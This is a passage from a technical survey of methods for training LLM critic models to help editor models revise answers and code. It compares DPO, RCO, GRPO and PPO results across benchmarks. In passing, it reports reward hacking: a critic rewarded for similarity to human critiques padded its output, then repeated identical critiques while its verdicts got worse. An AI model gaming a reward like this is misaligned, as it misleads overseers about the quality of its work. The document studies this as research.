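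Suppose the four critiques have utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Yu and colleagues used, $\log\hat{Z}$ is 7.65 and the loss sets these targets:

| Critique utility | Target change in log-probability | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.35 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 (two critiques) | −2.65 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | −6.65 | 0.001 |

A DPO pair records only which critique won. The loss is the same whether a critique with utility 0.9 beats one with 0.1 or a critique with 0.6 beats one with 0.5, and it keeps falling no matter how far apart training pushes the two critiques. Under RCO, the first pair should end up 8 nats apart and the second only 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also cites work showing that some preference gaps are larger than others.

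The extra detail depends on noisy measurements, though. Each critique's utility is measured from only five revisions, so for a critique whose revisions win half the time, the standard error is about 0.22. Dividing by $\beta$ turns that into an error of 2.2 nats in the target, so the difference between utilities of 0.6 and 0.5 is mostly noise. The targets are also capped at four times a critique's starting probability, because $\hat{Z}$ is an average over four critiques. If the critic writes an excellent critique (0.9) once in a hundred attempts and mediocre ones (0.5) otherwise, the exact formula would make the excellent one about 36 times as likely, but RCO's target would make it less than 4 times as likely. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that four critiques and five revisions may be too few.

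RCO is also an offline method. The starting critic writes all the critiques before training, as in ordinary DPO.

### What the two kinds of label achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the critics on 2,500 new prompts with five editors, one of which, LLaMA-3-70B, was not used in training. GPT-4 compared the revisions with the first answers. The table gives critique utility multiplied by 100. The score with no critique was 72.6.

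| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferred critiques (DPO) | Trained on preferred revisions (RCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Training on critique preferences made LLaMA-3-8B a worse critic and left every critic within two points of the score for no critique. UltraCM and Auto-J, which had already learned to write critiques by imitation, started below that score. For the strongest editor, LLaMA-3-70B, only the RCO critics improved on self-revision. It scored 87.5 when it revised its own answers alone, between 80 and 85 with the DPO critics, and between 89 and 94 with the RCO critics.

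RCO trained on almost the same quantity that this table reports, although with a different judge. If both judges like longer answers, a critic could score well by always asking for more detail. Benchmarks with known answers are a better check, and these are the results for LLaMA-3-8B as critic, averaged over the editors:

| What the editor received | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions) | MBPP (short programs) |
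|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | 42.1% | 17.1% | 52.5% | 35.8% |
| A request to revise | 54.4% | 22.9% | 54.8% | 37.2% |
| A critique before training | 58.1% | 25.4% | 59.4% | 39.3% |
| A critique after DPO | 60.8% | 21.9% | 59.2% | 39.0% |
| A critique after RCO | 71.0% | 32.3% | 67.7% | 41.1% |

Across five critics and ten such benchmarks, RCO beat training on critique preferences in all 50 comparisons and the untrained critic in 49. The gains are large in mathematics and small in programming, where running the code decides the score. These are net gains, so we can't tell from them how many correct answers became wrong after revision.

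Three doctoral students, rather than a model, compared critiques and revisions for 200 answers. They preferred the RCO critic's critiques in 38 per cent of cases and the DPO critic's in 29.5 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. For the revisions, the figures were 47.5 and 27 per cent, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers can evidently like a critique that doesn't help the editor. The DPO critic's critiques tended to be thorough but vague. One advised adding citations to academic studies, and the editor invented some.

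The students also agreed less often about critiques (59 to 63 per cent of the time) than about revisions (74 to 80 per cent). If people find critiques harder to compare, a judge model may too, and its labels will then contain more mistakes. The model judging revisions doesn't have to be very accurate. When LLaMA-3-8B judged the revisions that followed its own critiques, RCO reached 82.6. Even with PairRM as the judge, a small model that picks the better of two answers only 54 per cent of the time on a standard test, the trained critic scored 77.5, slightly above the untrained one.

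These results don't isolate the effect of the label, because the RCO and DPO critics also differed in their loss and training data. The RCO critics made five passes over 8,000 answers with a squared-error loss, while the DPO critics made one pass over 56,535 pairs from a larger set of answers. Yu and colleagues chose these numbers to equalise the number of judgments and training steps. The comparison lacks a DPO run on pairs ranked by critique utility, which would change the label and keep the loss.

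One check in the RCO paper suggests that the finer scale isn't the main reason for RCO's success. With only two critiques per answer and one revision per critique, RCO performed slightly worse but still much better than DPO. In Coffee-Gym, however, labels about critiques worked nearly as well as labels from revisions. Those critique labels came from known corrections, whereas Qwen had to judge which critique was right without them, so the poor result may apply only to critiques chosen by a judge without access to the answer.

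### Where DPO pairs go wrong

Even with better labels, DPO's pairs become less representative of the critic's output as the critic changes. The usual remedy is online DPO, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). At every step, the current model writes several texts for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes an intermediate approach that syncs the model writing the texts with the model in training only every few steps.

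*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of DPO consistently beat a single round, but that each round requires generating and labelling new texts. The judge must also be accurate on those new texts. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak judge that worked well on fixed pairs did much worse in online DPO, because the model's new texts became less and less like those the judge had seen. Unit tests don't have this problem, since they check the revised program, however unusual the critique.

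A critic that must end with a verdict in a fixed format may also lose that format during training. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of models that adjust sound settings, found that those trained using DPO with a weak KL constraint could lose the required output format. Models trained using GRPO kept it in every case, even with no KL constraint. However, GRPO's reward included a penalty for format errors, so sampling new outputs during training was not its only advantage.

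It is unclear how much stale pairs harm a critic. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models, which read two answers, write a critique comparing them and name the better one. They trained one version with DPO on texts sampled once, and another with GRPO, which sampled new texts throughout training. Averaged over seven benchmarks of the final verdict, DPO scored 65.8 per cent and GRPO 65.9 with Qwen3-4B, and 66.9 and 67.4 with the larger Gemma 3. The stale pairs seem to have done little damage, even though DPO went through them about 2.4 times with Qwen and 3.2 times with Gemma.

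In the same experiment, Li and colleagues sampled eight critiques for each of about 60,000 prompts. To form a pair, they needed at least one critique with the right verdict and one with the wrong verdict. Only 24,729 prompts qualified with Qwen and 18,900 with Gemma. GRPO also provides no training signal when all the attempts fail. RCO doesn't solve the problem either, because when all four critiques have equal utility, the target for each is its starting probability.

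When every critique in a group fails, *EnGRICH* shows the model one of them with notes on what the critique missed or got wrong, but not the correct verdict, and asks for another attempt. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one, and the model can learn from the difference between it and the remaining failures. Without this step, average scores fell by about one point for both models.

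A lucky edit causes the opposite problem, a difference between revisions that doesn't reflect the quality of the critiques. Suppose one critique leads to a good revision 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. If a developer runs the editor once after each and discards ties, 31 per cent of the remaining pairs favour the worse critique. With five revisions per critique, the share is still 21 per cent.

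Reward models have a similar problem, since a model that guesses will pick the better of two answers half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the critiques behind correct verdicts and counted 26 per cent as flawed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a human one, so some of these critiques may have made a sound point that the person didn't.

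DPO can also make a good critique less likely while still ranking it above a worse one, as Lambert observed. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many reports of DPO driving the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected text towards zero, and proposes variants that resist this. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers a partial explanation. One training step on a single pair made the preferred text more likely. When the researchers combined updates from many pairs, each pair's update also affected similar texts in other pairs, and the preferred text could lose probability.

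Very similar pairs seem to be especially risky. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), filtering them out can work better than adding an SFT term to the loss. For critics, however, filtering would also remove useful pairs, such as "The outer loop should start at index 0" and "The outer loop should start at index 2", which differ only in the detail that decides whether the editor succeeds. RCO's loss avoids the risk from similar pairs in principle because it sets a separate target for each critique, so the loss increases when a good critique falls below its target.

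### Rewarding resemblance to human critiques

Comparing a critic's output with human critiques is another way to reward it without running an editor. Wang and colleagues had their reward model write its own critique rather than training it to copy human ones, and a second model compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique. The reward model earned 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the arguments were similar enough, and nothing for a wrong verdict, however good its critique looked.

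The researchers first measured similarity by recall, the share of the human arguments that the model also made. The model learned to write many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. The researchers then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's arguments that match a human one. After long training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its verdicts got worse while the similarity reward rose. The researchers then instructed the model that compared the arguments to check for repetition first.

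With these repairs, the bonus modestly raised the average over seven benchmarks, from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (The paper prints 64.8 for the second figure, but its seven scores average 63.4.) The critiques also led to better revisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 87.2 per cent of programming problems when it revised answers using these critiques, compared with 82.3 per cent using critiques from a model rewarded only for its verdicts. In both cases Gemini started from two answers picked by the model trained with the bonus, so the difference comes from the critiques. But that model already reached 86.0 per cent by choosing the best of eight answers, with no critique or editing, so its critiques added little.

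*EnGRICH* turns human critiques into rubrics, short lists of points that a good critique of these particular answers should make. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs of answers. From these they trained one model to write rubrics for new pairs and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If a critique matches $m$ points, misses $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its score is

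$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores $4/7$, or 0.57. An error lowers the score more than an omission does. Repeating a point doesn't raise the score, since the rubric counts it once. Extra claims that the rubric doesn't mention don't lower it, which leaves some room for padding, but the trained model's critiques stayed about as long as those from other methods.

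| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| SFT on human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for agreeing with human critiques (RC-GRPO) | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| The method of Wang and colleagues | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2% | 70.3% |

SFT made the smaller model worse and the larger one better. It was trained on only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, so comparing it with the last two rows is unfair. RC-GRPO, an earlier method, used the same 12,000 pairs and beat SFT by 4.5 and 1.4 points. Human critiques therefore seem more useful for scoring a model's own critiques than as texts to copy, although RC-GRPO's reward also depended on whether the verdict was correct.

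These scores measure verdicts, but Li and colleagues also gave the critiques to two frozen editors. Critiques from *EnGRICH* led to the largest improvements over answering directly. Each reward model first picked the answers to edit, so the improvements reflect both selection and critique. Neither study included a critic rewarded for its revisions, and which reward produces more useful critiques for an editor remains untested.

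### When the reader is a person

Some critics should be judged by what readers think of their critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. Contractors rated its critiques, a reward model learned to predict those ratings, and PPO trained the critic to score well, without an editor revising anything.

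This is training on preferred critiques, the approach that did so badly against RCO, but here the contractors rating the critiques usually knew what a good one had to find. In most of the training data, the contractor had planted a subtle bug in the code and described it before rating critiques of that code. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters with no known bug to look for agreed less often, which led to a poorer reward model.

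Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, even though the human reviewers had spent a median of 50 minutes on each. A simple extrapolation suggests that a model without the special training would need roughly 30 times the pre-training compute to match CriticGPT's detection rate on planted bugs. The paper has no SFT critic for comparison, so it shows that this kind of reinforcement learning works, but not that it works better than imitation.

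Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. To manage this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest score. The score was the critique's predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on, so changing the bonus gives longer or shorter critiques without retraining. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. The researchers did not test whether ChatGPT would improve if its raters had this help, because doing so was too expensive.

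In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that explicitly accounts for the reader's time. They value a comment by its benefit if it is right, minus the effort of checking it and the expected harm of a false alarm. They accept missing some bugs so that programmers will keep reading the comments. RCO does not penalize a critic for length in this way, because the critic's editor reads everything. Trębacz and colleagues also warn against using one model both to review code for people and to score code during training, where false alarms matter less.

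Inside OpenAI, programmers change the code after 52.7 per cent of the deployed code reviewer's comments. This rate is close to a measure of revision quality, but it counts every change, so a programmer who follows bad advice counts the same as one who fixes a bug.

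## Contest programming: a supervised critic with no net gain, and PPO abandoned

Coffee-Gym's critics read only incorrect programs, so they could never break a correct one. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Xie and colleagues presented CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), a method for training a critic that reads both correct and incorrect programs a model writes for contest problems. After supervised training alone, the critic's advice fixed more incorrect programs than before but also broke more correct ones, leaving no net gain. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of solved problems from 8.36 to 11.76 per cent. The researchers had first tried PPO, but its value network was unstable, so they switched to GRPO.

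### Critiques written from test results

The critic and the editor both start as Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic is trained. The problems come from TACO, a collection of programming contest problems. Xie and colleagues kept 18,820 of them after removing malformed problems, duplicates and 47 that overlapped with their benchmarks.

For the supervised stage, the editor wrote one program per problem and the researchers ran it on the problem's tests. The outcome decided which hint the model received before it wrote a reference critique:

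| Test outcome | Hint |
|---|---|
| Every test passed | The draft is correct, so keep the feedback short and positive |
| Every test failed | The draft is entirely wrong, so ask for a fresh start |
| Some tests failed | An input, the expected output and the actual output |
| The program crashed | The code that failed and the error message |

The researchers instructed the model not to mention the hint or give away a solution, and discarded critiques that mentioned the hint anyway. They then trained the critic to write the remaining critiques from the problem and the program alone. This method requires no human critiques and no stronger model. It also avoids RL4F's mismatch between scripted and real errors, because the critic is trained on the editor's own programs. *ExecuCritic* (2026) extends the idea to a programming model that is still being trained, and trains the critic on that model's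 output as it changes.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the editor wrote four programs per problem. The critic wrote eight critiques of each program, the editor revised once after each critique, and the reward was 1 if the revision passed every test and 0 otherwise. Two passes over this data amount to about 1.2 million revisions, whereas the supervised stage used at most 18,820 critiques. The reinforcement learning stage therefore had far more data as well as a different objective, and the paper has no run that separates the effects of the two, such as rejection sampling with the same number of critiques.

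### More repairs and more damage

The main test is CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. It has 165 test problems, each run five times, so we can convert the published percentages into counts out of 825 programs.

| What the editor received | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first answers) | – | – | 65 (7.88%) |
| Raw test results | 20 (2.42%) | 11 (1.33%) | 74 (8.97%) |
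| A critique from the untrained model | 19 (2.30%) | 15 (1.82%) | 69 (8.36%) |
| A critique from the supervised critic | 29 (3.52%) | 25 (3.03%) | 69 (8.36%) |
| A critique from the critic after RL | 39 (4.73%) | 7 (0.85%) | 97 (11.76%) |
| A critique from the untrained model, written with test results | 32 (3.88%) | 0 | 97 (11.76%) |

Supervised training led to ten more repairs and ten more broken programs. The supervised critic's advice broke 25 of the 65 correct programs, or 38 per cent. Reinforcement learning added another ten repairs and prevented 18 of the breakages, so nearly two-thirds of its gain over supervised training came from doing less harm. The breakage figures rest on few problems, though. The 65 correct programs came from only 13 problems if the editor solved the same ones in every run.

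In the last row, the model could see the test results, and its critiques fixed 32 programs and broke none, so poor references don't explain the supervised critic's failure. The supervised critic learned from such critiques but had to write its own without the results, which is the hindsight problem described earlier. The critic trained with RL reached the same total as the critiques written from test results, without running any tests.

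### A better judge that condemned right programs

The paper measures the critic's verdicts of correct or incorrect by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong programs. Supervised training raised it from 61.19 to 68.55, and reinforcement learning added little, bringing it to 69.10. The two scores behind the average explain why a critic with better verdicts did more damage.

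Let $a$ be the number of right programs that the critic approves, $b$ the number of wrong programs that it rejects, and $m$ the number of mistaken verdicts. Then

$$F_{\text{right}} = \frac{2a}{2a+m}, \qquad F_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{2b}{2b+m}, \qquad a+b+m = 825$$

The supervised critic's two scores are 95.54 and 41.26. The paper attaches the higher one to programs that passed, which would require the critic to approve over 700 right programs when there were only 65, so the labels are probably switched. If they are, and if the scores come from the same 825 programs, the equations give these approximate counts:

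| Critic | Right programs called wrong (of 65) | Wrong programs approved (of 760) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22 | 143 |
| Supervised | 41 | 27 |
| After RL | 24 | 76 |

The supervised critic approved about 6 per cent of all programs, close to the true share of correct programs, 8 per cent, while the untrained model approved 23 per cent. Imitation seems to have taught the critic that correct programs are rare, but not how to recognise them. It rejected most of the correct programs, and the editor then changed many of them although they needed no fix. Macro F1 still rose, mainly because the critic approved far fewer incorrect programs.

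The revision reward treats the two kinds of mistake very differently. Suppose a program is right with probability $p$, criticism of a right program breaks it with probability $b'$, and criticism of a wrong one fixes it with probability $f$. If approval leaves the program unchanged, criticising it raises the expected reward only when

$$(1-p)\,f > p\,b', \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{f}{f+b'}$$

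By the counts above, the supervised critic's criticism fixed about 4 per cent of the wrong programs it rejected. If every breakage followed a mistaken rejection, it broke about 61 per cent of the right programs it rejected. The critic should then approve any program with more than a 6 per cent chance of being right. This would explain why the critic became more lenient after RL and approved about 76 wrong programs. Approving a wrong program loses little reward if the editor would probably have failed to repair it, but it misleads anyone who relies on the verdict. Xi and colleagues, who worked on mathematics, concluded that critics need a separate reward for correct verdicts.

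### Why Xie and colleagues dropped PPO

PPO's value network has to predict, at every token of a critique, a reward that arrives only after the editor has revised the program. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, had already noted that rewarding only the last token makes it harder to train an accurate value network. Xie and colleagues argue that credit assignment, or working out which tokens led to the reward, is especially hard for critiques because their parts depend on one another. A bad suggestion can lead to a failed program even when the analysis before it is correct, while a vague analysis may do no harm if the suggestion is right.

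In their PPO runs, the value network's average prediction was unstable, and they switched methods. The instability shows that their version of PPO was hard to train. They plot the predictions but report no pass rate for a critic trained with PPO, so we don't know how good its critiques would have been.

Xie and colleagues also give a mathematical reason, writing that the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of possible programs multiplied by the number of possible critiques. This is best read as a heuristic, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible critiques at their 768-token limit has more than 3,800 digits, and no training method could work with noise on that scale. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves a much milder bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average squared gradient of each token's log-probability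 is at most $C$, the variance of the simple policy gradient is at most $CH$ for a text of $H$ tokens. This bound grows with the length of the text and doesn't include the number of texts the model could have written.

### The editor's share of the noise

The editor's own randomness is a more concrete problem. For one flawed program, let $r(c)$ be the probability that a revision passes after critique $c$. The reward is 0 or 1, so its variance splits into two parts:

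$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_c\big(r(c)\big)}_{\text{critique part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_c\big[r(c)\,(1-r(c))\big]}_{\text{editor part}}$$

The critique part of the variance comes from real differences between critiques, which the critic should learn from, and the editor part comes from luck. Suppose half of the critiques lead to a fix 40 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. The critique part is then $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ and the editor part is $(0.24 + 0.09)/2 = 0.165$, so luck accounts for 88 per cent of the variance.

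If the editor revises $K$ times after each critique and the reward is the average, the editor part is divided by $K$:

| Revisions per critique | Critique part | Editor part | Critique's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.041 | 35% |
| 8 | 0.0225 | 0.021 | 52% |

The extra revisions have a price, since the same computing time could pay for more critiques. If noise in the gradient is proportional to noise in the reward, the best number of revisions is

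$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a critique}}{\text{cost of a revision}} \times \frac{\text{editor part}}{\text{critique part}}}$$

With equal costs, this is 2.7 in the example. Xie and colleagues used one, and Yu and colleagues used five. Making the editor always choose its most likely token would in theory remove the editor part, but an irrelevant change in the critique's wording could then determine whether the revision passes.

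Averaging also doesn't show whether the critique caused the fix. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a stricter reward for writing tasks. A critique earns credit only if it identifies a real weakness, the editor follows it, and the revision improves in that respect.

### A group of eight critiques

GRPO replaces the value network's prediction with the average reward of several critiques of the same program. With $G$ critiques, and $R_i$ for the reward after critique $i$, the advantage is

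$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If $k$ of the eight revisions pass, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(8-k)}$.

| Revisions that pass | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
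| 8 | 0 | – |

The second row describes a hard bug that the editor fixed after only one of the eight critiques. GRPO strongly reinforces that critique and weakly penalizes the other seven. The row with seven passes could describe a correct program that the editor broke after one bad critique. GRPO penalizes that critique heavily, which is useful training for a critic that breaks correct programs.

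*NGRPO* (2025) describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with equal rewards before each update because they give no signal. Such groups become more common as a model comes to always succeed or always fail on a given problem, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the gradient shrinks to zero as this happens. At the supervised critic's average rates on CodeContests, a group of eight would contain both successes and failures 98 per cent of the time for a correct program and 27 per cent for a wrong one. The true shares are lower because some bugs are nearly impossible to fix. Under GRPO, the critic therefore had more chances per program to learn to leave correct programs alone than to repair wrong ones.

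Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies the effect of luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a rare success gets a large weight even when the model reached it by chance. Suppose the editor fixes a bug 5 per cent of the time regardless of the critique. In 28 per cent of groups, exactly one revision will pass, and its critique will get an advantage of +2.65 even though it didn't help. These errors cancel over many groups, but they add noise that the group average can't remove.

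The training objective as printed in the CTRL paper contains the probabilities of programs, although the model in training writes critiques. With critiques in the right place, and following *DeepSeekMath* in treating each token separately, GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,d_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

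$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(c_{i,t}\mid q,y,c_{i,<t})}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(c_{i,t}\mid q,y,c_{i,<t})}, \qquad d_{i,t} = u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(c_{i,t}\mid q,y,c_{i,<t})}{p_\theta(c_{i,t}\mid q,y,c_{i,<t})}$$

The clipping is the same as in PPO. The term $d_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the starting model and is never negative. GRPO subtracts it in the objective, whereas PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward.

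Xie and colleagues say that GRPO gives more reliable credit assignment. But GRPO assigns the same $A_i$ to every token of a critique, so it avoids the problem that their value network failed to solve.

The supervised stage before GRPO may not be essential. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) describes critics that learn directly from whether an agent completes its task, without first training on supervised critiques.

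### Why PPO worked in Coffee-Gym

PPO produced the best critic in Coffee-Gym, so it can clearly train a code critic under some conditions. The two projects differed in several ways at once:

| | Coffee-Gym | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the critic | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Editor during training | Trained to follow advice, good or bad | An ordinary code model |
| Reward | Share of about 35 tests passed | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 |
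| Programs to criticise | Human programs, all wrong | The editor's own, right and wrong |

The editor and the reward probably made the value network's task easier in Coffee-Gym. Chae and colleagues report pass rates after correct and wrong critiques, in equal numbers. We calculate from these rates that the kind of critique explained about 0.6 per cent of the variance in passing before the editor was trained and about 6 per cent afterwards. The reward also gave partial credit, so two critiques could earn different scores even when neither led to a working program. But nobody has varied the editor and the reward separately, and Chae and colleagues didn't try GRPO.

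Batch size may also matter. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control tasks, mathematics and agents that issue computer commands. In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 answers, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 or more. For the agents, whose tasks are much longer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048. Xie and colleagues used batches of 1,024, so PPO might have gained them little even with a stable value network.

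*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), in which "critic" means a value network, makes it harder to blame PPO itself. The researchers stabilised training with several changes, such as keeping predictions within the possible range of rewards, and matched or beat group-based methods while using one answer per prompt. However, their experiments, like those of Wei and colleagues, involved models that solve tasks. A feedback model's reward also depends on whether the editor happens to succeed.

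### Repeated revision

Xie and colleagues trained the critic on single revisions, but its advice remained useful over several rounds of revision. The editor revises until the critic approves the program or the rounds run out.

| Critic | Right after 1 round | Right after 5 rounds | Broken after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 9.21% | 2.42% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 12.48% | 2.42% |
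| Qwen2.5-Coder after RL | 11.76% | 16.24% | 0.85% |

The trained critic's advice broke no more programs over five rounds than over one, and the final score was about double the editor's initial 7.88 per cent. The gains shrank in later rounds, presumably because the easier bugs were fixed first. The score was 15.15 per cent after three rounds and 16.24 after five. It would have been 17.8 and 22.0 if every round had fixed and broken programs at the same rates as the first.

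Xie and colleagues argued that critiques are worth more than fresh attempts by simulating a "strong" critic, which preserves 90 per cent of right programs and fixes 30 per cent of wrong ones per round, and a "weak" one, which preserves 70 and fixes 15. Their trained critic preserved 89 per cent on CodeContests, close to the strong critic's rate, but fixed only 5 per cent of wrong programs, a third of the weak critic's rate. The simulation therefore doesn't settle whether five revisions beat five new programs with the critic choosing among them.

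### Other editors and slower programs

Xie and colleagues also tested the critic with GPT-4o as the editor, and on two more benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems) and MBPP+ (basic exercises). The table gives Pass@1 after one revision.

| Editor | Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 7.88% | 30.54% | 77.83% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Untrained | 8.36% | 32.14% | 77.83% |
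| Qwen2.5-Coder | After RL | 11.76% | 33.21% | 78.84% |
| GPT-4o | None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| GPT-4o | Untrained | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o | After RL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

The trained critic helped GPT-4o on CodeContests, even though GPT-4o wrote much better programs than the editor the critic had trained with. GPT-4o reached 25.45 per cent after five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored 33.39 per cent with the trained critic and 35.36 per cent with the untrained one. The percentages imply 560 programs, so the gap is 11 programs and could be chance, but the trained critic was still behind after five rounds, with 34.11 per cent against 35.54. Averaged over the three benchmarks, training the critic improved GPT-4o's results by only 0.7 points after one round. None of these comparisons includes the supervised critic, so the finding that RL beats imitation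 rests on CodeContests alone.

The trained critic's advice also led to slower programs. On LiveCodeBench, 10.54 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder's first programs timed out. The share fell to 8.93 per cent after critiques from GPT-4o but rose to 16.61 per cent after critiques from the trained critic. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to more comprehensive solutions, but a program that times out fails, even if it might have passed with more time.

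One critique in the paper suggests another cause. The problem asks how many substrings of a string of zeros and ones contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The program counted each kind in a single pass along the string and added the two totals, so it counted any substring that met both conditions twice. Subtracting the overlap would have fixed it. The critic mentioned the overlap but advised the editor to check every substring with nested loops. That works for short strings but is too slow for long ones, since a string of 100,000 characters has about five billion substrings.

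The critic also tended to prompt large rewrites. On a scale where 1 means identical code, revisions guided by the trained critic had an average similarity of 0.31 to the original program, compared with 0.48 when the untrained model criticised its own work. The revision reward may have encouraged this, since over 90 per cent of the first programs on CodeContests were wrong, so a rewrite rarely risked breaking a correct one. The tendency could also come from the supervised stage, in which the hint for a program that failed every test was to ask for a fresh start. Measuring the similarity of revisions guided by the supervised critic would help to distinguish between these explanations.

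## Mathematics problems: what a reward from revisions leaves out

In contest programming, a supervised critic achieved no net gain until it was trained with a reward based on revised programs. Xi and colleagues gave critics for school mathematics problems the same kind of reward, with disappointing results. Depending on the details of the reward, the critic either let too many wrong answers stand or made too many right ones wrong. To address this, their method, Critique-RL, also rewards the critic for correctly judging whether the first answer is right. On competition problems, a small editor scored 44.2 per cent with a supervised critic, 46.1 with a critic trained on revisions alone, and 48.6 with Critique-RL.

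### Conservative and aggressive critics

The pilot experiment used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The critic and the editor both started as Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Xi and colleagues trained the editor to solve problems and follow critiques, then froze it. After SFT, they trained the critic with the policy gradient and a KL penalty, trying three rewards:

| First answer → revision | Final correctness | Change in correctness | Correction bonus |
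|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Rewarding final correctness or the change in correctness produced a conservative critic that encouraged the editor to leave answers alone, so the editor broke fewer right answers but fixed few additional wrong ones. The correction bonus produced an aggressive critic, and the editor fixed more wrong answers but still broke nearly as many right ones. Under every reward, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on either right or wrong answers and less accurate on the other kind.

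It is no surprise that the final-correctness and change rewards gave similar results. They differ only by $R(y)$, the correctness of the first answer, which is settled before the critic writes anything. The contribution of this term to the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q,y)\right] = R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid q,y) = R(y)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

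So the two rewards train the critic in the same direction on average. When training compares several critiques of the same answer, $R(y)$ cancels exactly, and each critique's advantage is the same under both rewards.

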